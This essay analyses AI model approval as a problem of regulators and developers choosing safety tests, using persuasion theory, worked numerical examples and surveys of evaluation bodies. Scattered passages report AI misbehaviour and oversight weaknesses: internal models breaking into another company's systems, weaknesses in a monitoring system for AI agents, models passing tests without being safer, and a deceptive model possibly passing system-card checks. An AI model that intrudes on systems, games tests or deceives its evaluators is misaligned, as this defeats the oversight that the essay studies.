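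Random assignment needs enough qualified evaluators. The Gujarat experiment covered the work of 42 auditing firms in its first year, but the pool of AI evaluators is small, and Kalkar and colleagues report that it overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, so an assignment might have to last for several releases. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books.

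Back-checks could work better for AI than for pollution. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, but a second evaluator could test exactly the same version of a model if the developer kept it available. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of the fund for these repeat tests and give neither the companies nor the first evaluator a veto over them.

The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants by the same methods, so a large gap usually meant the auditor was wrong. Two AI evaluators may disagree because one was better at drawing out a dangerous ability, and a bonus for agreement would then penalise the better evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators for carrying out an agreed plan, with no reward for a favourable finding or for finding more failures.

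### Who tests AI models now

Some governments already run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sets its own priorities. It examines whether models could help people misuse chemistry and biology or carry out cyberattacks, whether models can take sequences of actions on their own, and how they affect users and society, for instance by manipulating beliefs.

The Trump administration has asked companies to share previews of powerful new models with the US government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the testing the government controls. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super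 Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The case for public testing assumes that whoever picks the tests wants to know the truth. A government that wanted a model on the market quickly, or wanted to hold one company back, would have reason to choose tests selectively. The UK institute's US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

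The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also has a programme that evaluates models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which nine countries and the European Union work on shared methods, has changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes outside evaluators as crucial to trust in advanced AI. Such guidance can help outside evaluators choose better tests, but it does not require developers to give them access.

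Private evaluators have tried to set their own terms. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, RAND and SecureBio, published minimum conditions for independent evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that these conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should recuse themselves, and that the European AI Office has endorsed the key provisions. On recusal, Kalkar and colleagues support a rule that excludes anyone who directly holds shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does.

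### What the regulator may not know

A regulator that picks the test has to know what to look for. Developers hold the training data, the early error records and the logs of how their own staff use a model, and they release new models about every two months on average. A list of prescribed tests could go out of date before it is final.

Suppose that every unsafe model has one of two flaws, and the regulator's test finds the first but misses the second. If the second flaw accounts for one unsafe model in ten, the test is still useful, though it is worth 0.16 per model instead of 0.4. If the second flaw accounts for half of them, a model that passes has only a 0.57 probability of being safe, so the regulator refuses every model and the test is worthless. The regulator does even worse if it doesn't know about the second flaw. It then approves the 70 in every hundred models that pass, 30 of them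 unsafe, and loses 80, while refusing every model would lose nothing.

### Fixed tests become targets

A good test can also become less informative if developers know what is in it, because they can train their models to pass without making them safer. The test becomes worthless once unsafe models pass a sixth as often as safe ones. The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret.

Dave and colleagues built a simulated AI market to study that remedy. Six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the news media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers interacted over 40 monthly rounds. Each developer had a level of ability in each of six areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety, and directed its research partly towards whatever it thought the benchmarks rewarded. Language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in some runs, and simple rules made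 them in others. For each of 13 benchmarks, Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a developer's published score and how well its model served the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark.

When the evaluator moved from fully public benchmarks to fully secret ones, the gap shrank on ten benchmarks and widened on three in the runs with language models. It shrank on nine and widened on four in the runs with simple rules. The clinical reasoning benchmark was one of those where the gap widened. Its public version mainly rewarded knowledge, while the secret one gave more credit for general reasoning, at which the developers were already strong. Scores went up, although the models served customers no better. When the secret versions rewarded exactly the same skills as the public ones, the gap did not consistently widen on any benchmark.

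Dave and colleagues offer these results as hypotheses to test, and the results are weak evidence about real markets. The simulation assumed the mismatch between public and secret versions, and which benchmarks got worse depended partly on which others were in use. The gap concerns customers' satisfaction rather than safety. The simulated market also relies on public leaderboards, and Dave and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism would operate where a regulator has to approve each product. Still, the clinical example suggests checking that secret questions measure the same thing as the published standard.

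Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the test. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute suggests a compromise in which evaluators disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as cyberattack datasets, to prevent misuse and keep them out of models' training data.

### Access by negotiation

Even a well-informed public tester needs access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

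Outside evaluators have had their deepest access so far in embedded assessments, where they work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe early assessments of this kind. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI after its internal models had broken into another company's systems. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Both assessments produced useful findings, but the evaluators did not set the limits on their work.

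A regulator that chooses or runs the tests needs a way to respond when a developer refuses to cooperate. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that no company could pass by withholding information. In the running example, this works without a commitment when the regulator's prior is 0.4, because it would refuse an untested model anyway. At a prior of 0.9, it would rather approve the model untested, so the finding would discourage withholding only if the regulator had committed to refusing approval. Public testing therefore does not always remove the need for commitment.

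### Leaving the choice to those who know most

A supporter of a committed rule can reply that the regulator should set the standard of proof and let the developer choose the test, since the developer usually knows its own model best. In the example with two flaws, a regulator that knows both flaws exist but can test for only one gets at most 0.16 from its own test, and possibly nothing. Under the certainty-only rule, the developer has to test for both flaws to win any approvals, and the regulator gets 0.4 without designing either test.

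This is a strong reply, but it doesn't solve the knowledge problem. Under a committed rule, the regulator doesn't have to invent tests, but it still has to understand them, because it can't calculate the posterior without knowing how often an unsafe model would pass a test someone else designed. If it doesn't know about the second flaw, it will treat passing the first test as proof of safety, and its strict rule won't protect it.

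The two approaches can also work together. Suppose the regulator can credibly commit to a bar of at most 0.95 and has the test described earlier, which passes 95 per cent of safe models and 1 per cent of unsafe ones. The developer can then add its own evidence.

| Regulator's approach | Regulator's payoff per model |
|---|---|
| Case by case, developer's test only | 0 |
| Bar of 0.95, developer's test only | 0.32 |
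| Case by case, after the regulator's own test | 0.36 |
| Bar of 0.95, after the regulator's own test | 0.37 |

The bar adds a little to the regulator's test because it limits what the developer can do with the 614 models that failed. With the bar at 0.95, the developer can mix only about one unsafe model with the 20 safe ones, instead of five. A weaker public test might add nothing to the bar. If that test passed 5 per cent of unsafe models, the posterior after a pass would be 0.93, below the bar. The developer would then test further until the posterior reached exactly 0.95, and the regulator would end up with the same 0.32 as if it had run no test.

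The regulator could also let the developer test first and then buy more information from it. Gao and Luo cite a 2021 model by Yamashita and Zhu in which a receiver contracts with the sender for additional evidence after a first round of persuasion, and both end up better off. The regulator could also borrow the back-checks from Gujarat. The developer would run its own tests, and a public institute would repeat a random share of them without warning. This would discourage false reports while leaving the choice and design of the tests to the developer.

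Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the evaluator would record its questions, its methods and the evidence it needs before testing began. A developer that objected to a request could draw on its own knowledge to offer other evidence instead, and an independent arbitrator would decide whether that evidence was good enough.

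## When refusal is not the worst outcome for every developer

Leaving the choice of test to the developer works only if the developer has something to lose when its evidence is weak. In the running example it always does, because approval is worth 1 and refusal 0 whether or not the model is safe. But a real company that would have to pay for any damage might be relieved when the regulator refuses an unsafe model, and one with eager buyers abroad might not mind refusal much. A committed rule can still work in such cases, but only if the regulator can threaten a decision that would hurt the developer while the model's safety is still in doubt.

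### A common worst outcome

Gao and Luo prove that a receiver can secure every possible allocation, at every prior, if and only if the worst-outcome condition holds. The earlier argument for refusing every doubtful model proves one direction, since no allocation can give a developer less than its worst outcome. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* has a similar result for senders that rank all outcomes the same way whatever the truth is. Gao and Luo need only the worst outcome to stay the same.

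For the other direction, suppose that no single outcome is worst for every type, and consider the allocation that gives each type its own worst outcome. The developer can run a test that mixes all the types together. Whatever outcome the regulator picks, at least one type prefers it to its own worst outcome, so the developer does better on average than by revealing the truth. The regulator therefore cannot implement that allocation.

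A regulator may not want that allocation, but the same argument rules out any allocation that gives two types different outcomes when each type gets the outcome it likes least. Gao and Luo state that a receiver can secure its ideal allocation whenever that allocation avoids this problem, but the three-type example in their March 2024 version is a counterexample. In that example, the receiver gives no type its worst outcome, yet the sender still gains by mixing all three types.

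### When there are only two decisions

Gao and Luo describe exactly which allocations the regulator can secure at every prior when it can only approve or refuse. The regulator must approve every type that prefers approval at least as often as every type that prefers refusal. When types agree on which decision is better, the regulator can threaten them with the other decision, so it can vary approval among them however it likes.

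The strength of the developer's preferences does not matter. In the grant example, the only condition was that promising projects win at least as often as poor ones. Different payoffs would have changed the belief at which a researcher is hardest to punish, but not that condition.

A regulator that wants to approve safe models and refuse unsafe ones therefore meets the condition even if developers must pay for any harm. Suppose a developer owes damages of *H* for releasing an unsafe model, so approval of that model is worth 1 − *H* to the developer. If *H* exceeds 1, refusal is no longer always the developer's worst outcome, but the certainty-only rule still leads developers to reveal whether their models are safe.

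If a share *u* of unsafe models pass the developer's test and win approval, the developer's expected payoff changes by 0.6*u*(1 − *H*), which is negative once *H* exceeds 1. The developer then wants to catch every unsafe model itself, so the regulator would not need the rule. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so damages may do less to align its interests with the regulator's when the possible harm is catastrophic.

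### A clean firm that gains from a fine

Committed rules work poorly when the types that prefer a decision are the ones the regulator wants to keep it from. An earlier version of Gao and Luo's paper illustrated this with a model of pollution audits in which a clean firm gains slightly from a wrongful fine. Such a firm might, for example, win compensation on appeal. The payoffs below are invented but share that feature.

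| | Fine | No fine |
|---|---|---|
| Clean firm's payoff | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dirty firm's payoff | −1 | 0 |
| Regulator's payoff if the firm is clean | 0 | 1 |
| Regulator's payoff if the firm is dirty | 1 | 0 |

The regulator wants to fine dirty firms and not clean ones, but clean firms prefer to be fined and dirty firms prefer not to be. Under the two-decision result, it must fine clean firms at least as often as dirty ones. The best it can do is ignore the evidence and treat both types alike, fining everyone if most firms are dirty and nobody if most are clean. If half of all firms are dirty, the regulator is right half the time, as it would be without any audits.

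A clean firm's payoff of 0.1 from a wrongful fine makes a surprisingly large difference. If that payoff were 0 or negative, a fine would be the worst outcome for both types, and the regulator could fine exactly the dirty firms.

Most of the damage comes from requiring firms to test truthfully, since a rule based only on posteriors can sometimes achieve more with noisy tests. Suppose the regulator instead fines any firm whose probability of being dirty is above one in eleven. At exactly one in eleven, a fine leaves the firm no better or worse off on average, because ten chances of gaining 0.1 offset one chance of losing 1. Take a hundred firms, fifty of them dirty. If they reveal nothing, the regulator fines them all. The dirty firms lose 50 in total and the clean ones gain 5, for a net cost of 45. If their audits expose 45 of the dirty firms and leave the other five mixed in with the fifty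 clean ones, the regulator fines only the 45, and the cost is the same. No other audit costs the firms less. The regulator can break the tie by letting off one in a hundred of the firms proven dirty, which makes this audit the firms' only best choice.

The regulator now decides correctly in about 95 per cent of cases instead of 50. If a clean firm gained only 0.01 from a wrongful fine, the audits would expose 49.5 of the 50 dirty firms on average, so a tiny payoff does only a little harm. But the results depend on the prior share of dirty firms. If only a fifth of firms were dirty, the same rule would expose just 60 per cent of them.

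A surcharge could also solve the problem, although the receiver in Gao and Luo's model cannot charge or pay the senders. If the regulator could add 0.2 to the fine whenever an audit left it in doubt, a clean firm would get −0.1 in total and a dirty firm −1.2. Both would like this less than anything else the regulator could do, so the worst-outcome condition would hold and every allocation would be achievable. The surcharge only has to exceed what a clean firm gains from a wrongful fine, and no truthful firm would ever pay it. A court might still object to charging a firm that nobody has shown to be dirty.

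There are probably few real firms that hope for a fine. The Gujarat audits failed for the simpler reason that plants chose and paid their own auditors.

### Releasing the model somewhere else

An AI developer that fails to get approval in one country can release its model in another, withdraw it, or keep it for its own staff. If the best of these options is worth *w* to the developer, on a scale where approval is worth 1, then refusal is worth *w* instead of 0. Refusal is still the worst outcome as long as approval leaves these options open, because approval can then only add to them. If approval came with duties so expensive that the developer preferred refusal, it could choose not to apply.

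The reward for testing shrinks when a developer still gets something after a refusal. Under the certainty-only rule, a developer that reveals nothing gets *w*, while one that tests truthfully gets 1 for each safe model and *w* for each unsafe one. Truthful testing is therefore worth 0.4(1 − *w*) more than silence. If *w* is 0.8, the difference is 0.08, so a developer would skip a test that cost 0.1. It would run the same test if refusal left it with nothing, because the difference would then be 0.4.

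A developer's alternative to approval may be worth more if its model is safe than if it is unsafe. Only the value for a safe model affects the decision to test, because under this rule the regulator refuses unsafe models whatever the developer does. Gao and Luo's result on awarding a single good to whoever maximises the applicants' total payoff also allows outside options to depend on the applicant's type.

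The rule can fail, however, if the value of going elsewhere depends on what the tests reveal. Suppose foreign customers will buy a refused model, giving the developer a payoff of 0.5, as long as the model has at least a 0.3 chance of being safe. If the developer reveals everything, the regulator approves its safe models, nobody buys its unsafe ones, and its expected payoff is 0.4. If it reveals nothing, the chance that a model is safe stays at 0.4, so the developer can sell abroad and get 0.5. It does even better with a test that proves one model in seven safe and leaves each of the others with exactly a 0.3 chance of being safe, for an expected payoff of 1/7 + 6/7 × 0.5, or about 0.57.

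The home regulator then approves 14 models in a hundred instead of 40. The developer still prefers approval to refusal at every posterior, but it now suffers a loss that the regulator does not control when tests prove a model unsafe.

### Penalties for proven danger

A law can create the same problem by penalising developers for what their tests reveal. Suppose the regulator in the running example uses the certainty-only rule, and the law also penalises the developer if the evidence points to danger.

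A penalty proportional to the probability of danger does not change which test the developer chooses. If the penalty is *k*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the posterior probability of safety, the expected penalty is *k* times the average posterior probability of danger. That average equals the prior probability of danger, 0.6, whatever the test, so the expected penalty is 0.6*k* even if the developer tests nothing. The developer therefore still chooses the test that maximises its chance of approval.

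Suppose the penalty is a fixed amount *L* that applies only if the probability of safety falls below 0.1. A developer that tests truthfully has a 40 per cent chance of approval and a 60 per cent chance of incurring the penalty, so its expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.6*L*. It can avoid the penalty with a test that groups some safe models with the unsafe ones. Of 900 models, 360 are safe and 540 are unsafe. If the test groups 60 safe models with all the unsafe ones, each of the 600 models in that group has a posterior probability of safety of exactly 0.1, which is just high enough to avoid the penalty. The test proves the other 300 models safe, so the developer's chance of approval and its expected payoff are both one third.

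| Penalty *L* | Payoff from truthful testing | Payoff from mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.33 |

The two payoffs are equal when 0.4 − 0.6*L* = 1/3, so *L* = 1/9, or about 0.11. The concave envelope shows that no other test does better. A straight line from a payoff of −*L* at posterior 0 to a payoff of 1 at posterior 1 has a height of 0.1 − 0.9*L* at posterior 0.1, where the developer's actual payoff is 0. When *L* exceeds 1/9, that height is negative, so the envelope passes through the actual payoff instead, and the developer's best test has posteriors of 0.1 and 1.

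A penalty worth about a ninth of an approval is therefore enough to stop the developer from proving any model dangerous. The regulator still refuses all 540 unsafe models, but it also refuses 60 safe ones, and its payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.33 per model. It also cannot tell anyone else which of the 600 are dangerous. A penalty that applied to every posterior below 0.3 would do more damage, because once *L* exceeded 0.43, the developer would prove only one in seven models safe.

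The worst-outcome condition does not hold here, even though every developer likes refusal with a penalty least. A punitive rule has to hurt the developer when the regulator is unsure, but this regulator can impose the penalty only when it is nearly certain of danger. Under that limit, the regulator in this example does better with refusal alone. If it could impose the penalty at every posterior below 1, mixing would not help the developer, and truthful testing would again be its only best reply. But if *L* were above two thirds, truthful testing would be worth less than nothing to the developer, and it would prefer not to apply.

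### Whether liability puts companies off testing

Economists have studied similar effects in ordinary product safety. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse firms that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. They find that firms learn less when they must disclose the results.

For example, suppose a firm's product is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. The firm earns 10 if consumers learn it is low-risk, 2 if they learn it is high-risk, and 5 if they know nobody has tested it. If the law requires disclosure, testing raises the firm's average earnings from 5 to 6, so the firm will pay at most 1 for a test. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can hide a bad result. Consumers will be suspicious of its silence, but they can't be sure it has tested, so the firm might still earn 4 by staying silent. It then averages 7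 if it tests and earns 4 if it doesn't, so it will pay up to 3 for a test.

Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, since firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary but hide the bad news. The effect of the disclosure rule also depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Consumers expect full compensation, so they do not care about the risk and the disclosure rule makes no difference. As with the proportional penalty, the firm owes the same for a given harm whether or not it tested for it. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took too little care. Firms in the model always take enough care to avoid paying, so the disclosure rule matters just as it would without liability. The model leaves out the fear that a plaintiff will use a company's own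 test results to prove negligence.

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) finds a stronger effect when a regulator acts only after a product is on the market. In its model, a firm divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. The regulator can fine the firm or ban the product if it has proof of harm, and may be able to ban the product without proof. When the rules lead the regulator to act efficiently, the firm investigates nothing. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so proof of harm can only bring a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such a product, but a firm that proved the extent of the harm would lose all its profit in fines, so it gains nothing from investigating.

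The remedy is to make firms worse off if they stay ignorant than if they investigate, either by letting the regulator ban untested products even when the expected harm is small, or by limiting fines when the expected harm is large. Both make the regulator's later decisions less efficient. When firms race for the whole market, each investigates less than a monopolist would, because investigating weakens its position in the race. Together they may still learn more than a monopolist because several firms are investigating, especially if luck largely decides who wins.

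Figueroa and colleagues mention AI companies that have disbanded safety or ethics teams, and cite a 2024 finding that nearly 90 per cent of AI companies do no research on responsible AI. Neither fact shows that liability was the reason, since competition for customers and researchers could have had the same result.

Cyber insurance provides some practical evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that companies and insurers trying to limit their liability sometimes turn to lawyers before safety engineers, and bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper says there is no reason to expect AI to be different, and recommends disclosure requirements and a government database that accepts anonymous reports. But this evidence is about investigations after something has gone wrong, when a company has already suffered the loss and may see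 little to gain from a written account of its causes. A developer seeking approval, however, needs test results to get it.

The chilling effect should therefore be weaker for tests that a committed rule requires than for tests a developer could skip. Polinsky and Shavell make the related point that mandatory disclosure would do no harm if the government could perfectly regulate what firms investigate. Once a developer has enough evidence for approval, however, further tests could only expose it to liability.

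Less activity is not always a loss, either. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022) compare liability with approval before release and withdrawal afterwards. They conclude that the law should shield firms from liability when their activities bring large benefits to others, to avoid discouraging those activities, but should use liability to curb excessive experimentation when those benefits are small. Experimentation in their paper includes putting a product into use and learning from what happens. A regulator would want AI developers to respond to liability by releasing fewer untried models, but not by running fewer tests before release.

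## When no available test can settle whether a model is safe

Punishing developers for doubtful evidence gives them a reason to test only if some test can remove the doubt. If no conclusive test exists, the certainty-only rule refuses every model, including the safe ones. The regulator then gets a payoff of 0, the same as a regulator who decides case by case and faces only one developer.

### A good test that makes mistakes

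Suppose the best available test passes 95 per cent of safe models and 5 per cent of unsafe ones, and the developer can run either this test or any noisier version of it. Of a thousand models in the running example, 380 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones pass. A model that passes therefore has a 380/410, or about 93 per cent, chance of being safe. Approving all 410 is worth 380 − 120 = 260, or 0.26 per model in the original thousand, and no approval rule can give the regulator more.

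The regulator gets the full 0.26 if it sets its bar at exactly 0.38/0.41. A pass on a noisier test would fall short of that bar, so the developer runs the best test it has. With the case-by-case bar of 0.8, the developer makes the test noisier by also passing about 68 randomly chosen models from the 590 that would otherwise fail. Then 478 models pass, of which 382 are safe and 96 are unsafe. The posterior probability that a passing model is safe is 0.8, and the regulator breaks even.

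| Bar | Chance of approval | Regulator's payoff per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (case by case) | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.927 (exactly 0.38/0.41) | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the approval bar slightly too high is much worse for the regulator than setting it slightly too low, which does little harm. At 0.95, no test can win approval, so the developer has no reason to run one and the regulator loses all the benefit of testing. The regulator therefore needs to know how good the best test is, which it did not need to know when a conclusive test was available.

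If the regulator is unsure how good the best available test is, it should lean towards the lower bar. Suppose the best test might instead pass 98 per cent of safe models and 2 per cent of unsafe ones, so that a model that passes has a 0.97 probability of being safe. A bar of 0.927 is worth 0.26 if the regulator's first guess was right and 0.27 if the better test exists. A bar of 0.97 is worth 0 if the first guess was right and 0.34 if the better test exists. The regulator would have to be more than 77 per cent sure that the better test exists for the higher bar to be the better choice.

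A committed rule or competition can help only if passing the best available test is enough to justify approval. If the regulator's loss from approving an unsafe model were 13 instead of 4, it would do better to refuse even the models that passed. No result the developer could produce would then justify approval, so the regulator would need a better test.

### When the regulator does not know which tests exist

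In *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (revised July 2026), Bergemann, Gan and Li study a receiver that can commit but doesn't know which tests the sender can run or exactly what the sender wants. They begin with a receiver that knows both. It can use a rule called "shoot-the-agent", under which it names the best test the sender can run and promises to make the best decision on the result. If the sender runs any other test, the receiver takes the decision the sender likes least, whatever the result.

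In the example, the regulator would name the 95/5 test, approve the models that passed it and refuse any developer that ran something else. It would get 0.26. But if it named the 98/2 test and the developer could run only the 95/5 one, it would refuse everyone. If it named the 95/5 test and a developer ran the 98/2 one, the rule as written would punish that developer for running the better test. Bergemann, Gan and Li similarly object to Gao and Luo's approach because threatening a sender with its worst outcome works badly when the sender has no test that fully reveals the truth.

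### Fixing the share of approvals

Their alternative is a quota rule. The receiver fixes the overall probability of each decision in advance, whatever test the sender chooses. It then matches decisions to test results as well as it can while keeping to those probabilities. For example, a regulator with an approval quota of 41 per cent would approve the 41 per cent of models with the best results.

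The argument for quotas relies on what the paper calls partial alignment. The sender's payoff is the receiver's payoff plus a bias that depends only on the decision. For a developer, this could mean that it cares about the benefits and harms of its model as the regulator does, but also gains a fixed amount *B* from approval:

developer's payoff = regulator's payoff + *B* × chance of approval.

Even if *B* is so large that the developer would always want approval, a quota makes the chance of approval the same for every test, so the last term is a constant. The developer can then improve its payoff only by improving the regulator's, which it does by running the best test it has. The regulator doesn't need to know *B*, or even whether it is positive. If it knows which tests are possible, it can set a quota that gets it everything the best test can provide. Here that quota is 41 per cent, and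 it is worth 0.26 to the regulator.

If the regulator doesn't know which tests are possible, it has to choose one quota for all cases. Bergemann, Gan and Li judge a rule by its regret, the gap between what the regulator gets and what it could have got if it had known the developer's preferences and tests. They prove that the rule with the smallest worst-case regret is always a quota rule.

In the running example, the best quota balances the regret in two extreme cases. If a perfect test exists, the 40 per cent of models that are safe could all be approved, but a regulator with a low quota *q* approves only a share *q* of models, so its regret is 0.4 − *q*. If no informative test exists, the regulator must still approve a share *q*, at an average loss of 2 per approved model, so its regret is 2*q*. The two regrets are equal at *q* = 2/15, or about 13 per cent, where each is about 0.27. Refusing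 every model or deciding case by case would risk a regret of 0.4.

The paper also shows that asking the sender which tests it can run doesn't help, even if the sender can hide tests but not invent them. The best rule assigns the same quota whatever the answer.

### What a quota would mean for AI models

A regulator with this quota would approve about 13 of every hundred comparable models. With the 95/5 test, 41 of the hundred would pass, and the regulator would reject two-thirds of them. With a perfect test, it would reject two-thirds of the models it knew to be safe. Each model would in effect be approved at random, with a probability that depends on its test result.

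The forced approvals are more dangerous. If developers have no informative test, the regulator must still approve 13 models in a hundred and lose about 27. The quota also depends on the regulator's prior that 40 models in a hundred are safe. If only 5 were safe, a perfect test would identify them, but the quota would force the regulator to approve about 8 unsafe models as well, for a net loss of about 28. The certainty-only rule would have gained 5. If the regulator applied the quota as a yearly count, a flaw shared by every model would lead to 13 unsafe approvals and a loss of 52.

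The paper gives the example of a chief executive who tells each division to cut a tenth of its staff, however the manager evaluates them. Every division has a weakest tenth, but it is possible that fewer than a tenth of a year's AI models are safe. The paper also suggests quotas for people who rely on AI agents, such as a user who commits to approving 5 per cent of flagged transactions. A quota seems to suit this case better, because the user makes many similar decisions and can survive some bad ones.

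A developer that cares only about approval, like the one in the running example, is indifferent between all tests under a quota, and will run none if testing costs anything. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* covers this case in an appendix. If an indifferent developer chooses the test that is best for the regulator, the same quota remains optimal. If it chooses the worst one, the optimal quota is whatever would be best with the least informative test the developer might run. When that test reveals nothing and the prior is 0.4, the regulator refuses everyone.

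### Developers that might want anything

Partial alignment rules out many preferences, such as those of a developer that gains more from releasing an unsafe model than a safe one. In another appendix, the developer's preferences can depend on the truth in any way. A quota rule still minimises worst-case regret, but the quota is again the one suited to the least informative test. If the prior favours refusal and the developer might reveal nothing, the regulator should refuse every model, whatever the evidence.

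The argument for a ban is weaker than it looks, because refusing everyone and deciding case by case have the same worst-case regret in the example, 0.4. A case-by-case regulator never does worse than 0, and it does better whenever a developer happens to produce good evidence. So when the regulator knows nothing about what developers want, the result gives it no reason to make any promise.

The result is more useful if the regulator is sure to have some minimum evidence. If a public testing institute could run the 95/5 test on every model, the least informative outcome would be worth 0.26, and the regulator could get that much whatever the developer wanted.

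### Approval that becomes more likely with better evidence

Regulators know something about what developers want, because most companies that apply for approval want it. To see how much this helps, suppose the regulator refuses any model whose posterior probability of being safe, *p*, is below 0.8, and otherwise approves it with probability 5*p* − 4. The chance of approval is then 0 when *p* is 0.8, one half when *p* is 0.9, and 1 when *p* is 1.

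The quantity 5*p* − 4 is also the regulator's expected payoff from approving the model. The developer's overall chance of approval therefore equals the payoff a case-by-case regulator would get from the same test, so the developer picks the test that such a regulator would pick. Blurring no longer helps, and the regulator needn't know which tests exist. The table compares this graduated rule with the others. The quota row assumes that the developer cares at least slightly about safety.

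| Rule | No informative test | 95/5 test | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case by case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty-only | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Bar of 0.927 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Quota of 13 per cent | −0.27 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Graduated approval | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

With the 95/5 test, the graduated rule refuses over a third of the models that pass, even though the regulator would rather approve them all, so the rule still requires a binding promise. A public lottery over AI releases would also be hard to defend. Letting the developer release the model to more users as the evidence improves might work in much the same way, if the harm from an unsafe model grows in proportion to the number of users.

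### Whether competitors can show what is possible

Competition might supply the knowledge that the regulator lacks. What follows is an argument, not a published theorem.

It is strongest when a hostile rival can test the developer's model. Suppose the best test either company can run is the 95/5 test, and both can also run any noisier version of it. The regulator can't learn whether the model is safe, but it can learn whether the model would pass the best test. Approving a model that would pass is worth 0.63 on average, and approving one that would fail is worth −3.83. Apart from the numbers, this is the same contest between a developer and a rival as before, so the rival would again undermine any noisier test. The regulator would end up with the result of the best test, which is worth 0.26 to it on average, even if it didn't know that this was the best test.

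When developers test only their own models, the incentive is less helpful. Suppose the regulator uses a bar of 0.927, developer A has the 98/2 test, and developer B knows only the 95/5 test. As before, approval is worth 1 to a developer alone in the market and 0.6 to one that shares it. If A ran its better test openly, the regulator would learn that a posterior of 0.97 is possible and might raise the bar for both.

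| What A does | What happens to B | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the better test | Passes the old bar as usual | 0.35 |
| Reveals it, and B can't copy it | Never wins approval | 0.40 |
| Reveals it, and B copies it | Meets the new bar with the same test | 0.34 |

A gains by revealing the test only if B can't copy it. But in that case the regulator shouldn't apply the higher bar to B, because it could usefully have approved B's models at the old one. If B could copy the test, the regulator would gain from knowing about it, but A would prefer to keep it secret. A regulator that wanted developers to share better tests would have to reward them, perhaps by keeping the old bar for the developer that came forward.

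### How conclusive AI safety tests are

Current AI safety tests are far from conclusive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over a hundred experts, concluded that researchers can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. In mature safety-critical industries, by contrast, systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. A regulator with a bar of 0.95 would need quantifiable assurances to know whether a model had met it.

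According to the same report, several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The certainty-only rule would have blocked those models. Whether that would have been better depends on how well the safeguards worked, which would also have to be tested.

Bengio and colleagues also found that good test scores don't reliably predict how a model behaves in use. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. A developer that can choose the format can therefore make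 a test more lenient without appearing to.

System cards have prompted a similar complaint. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist asked whether a deceptive model would have produced much the same findings as those in the system card Anthropic published for Claude 4 in 2025. The question matters because if unsafe models pass a test as often as safe ones, the regulator can't use the result to tell them apart. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude 4 was dangerous, but said that little of that doubt came from evidence in the card.

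Anthropic made a stronger claim in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release. According to Redwood Research, the company argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model, meaning one that consistently pursued its own goals. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, by Anthropic's account, the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. A 24-hour review before wider internal use had been too short to reveal them.

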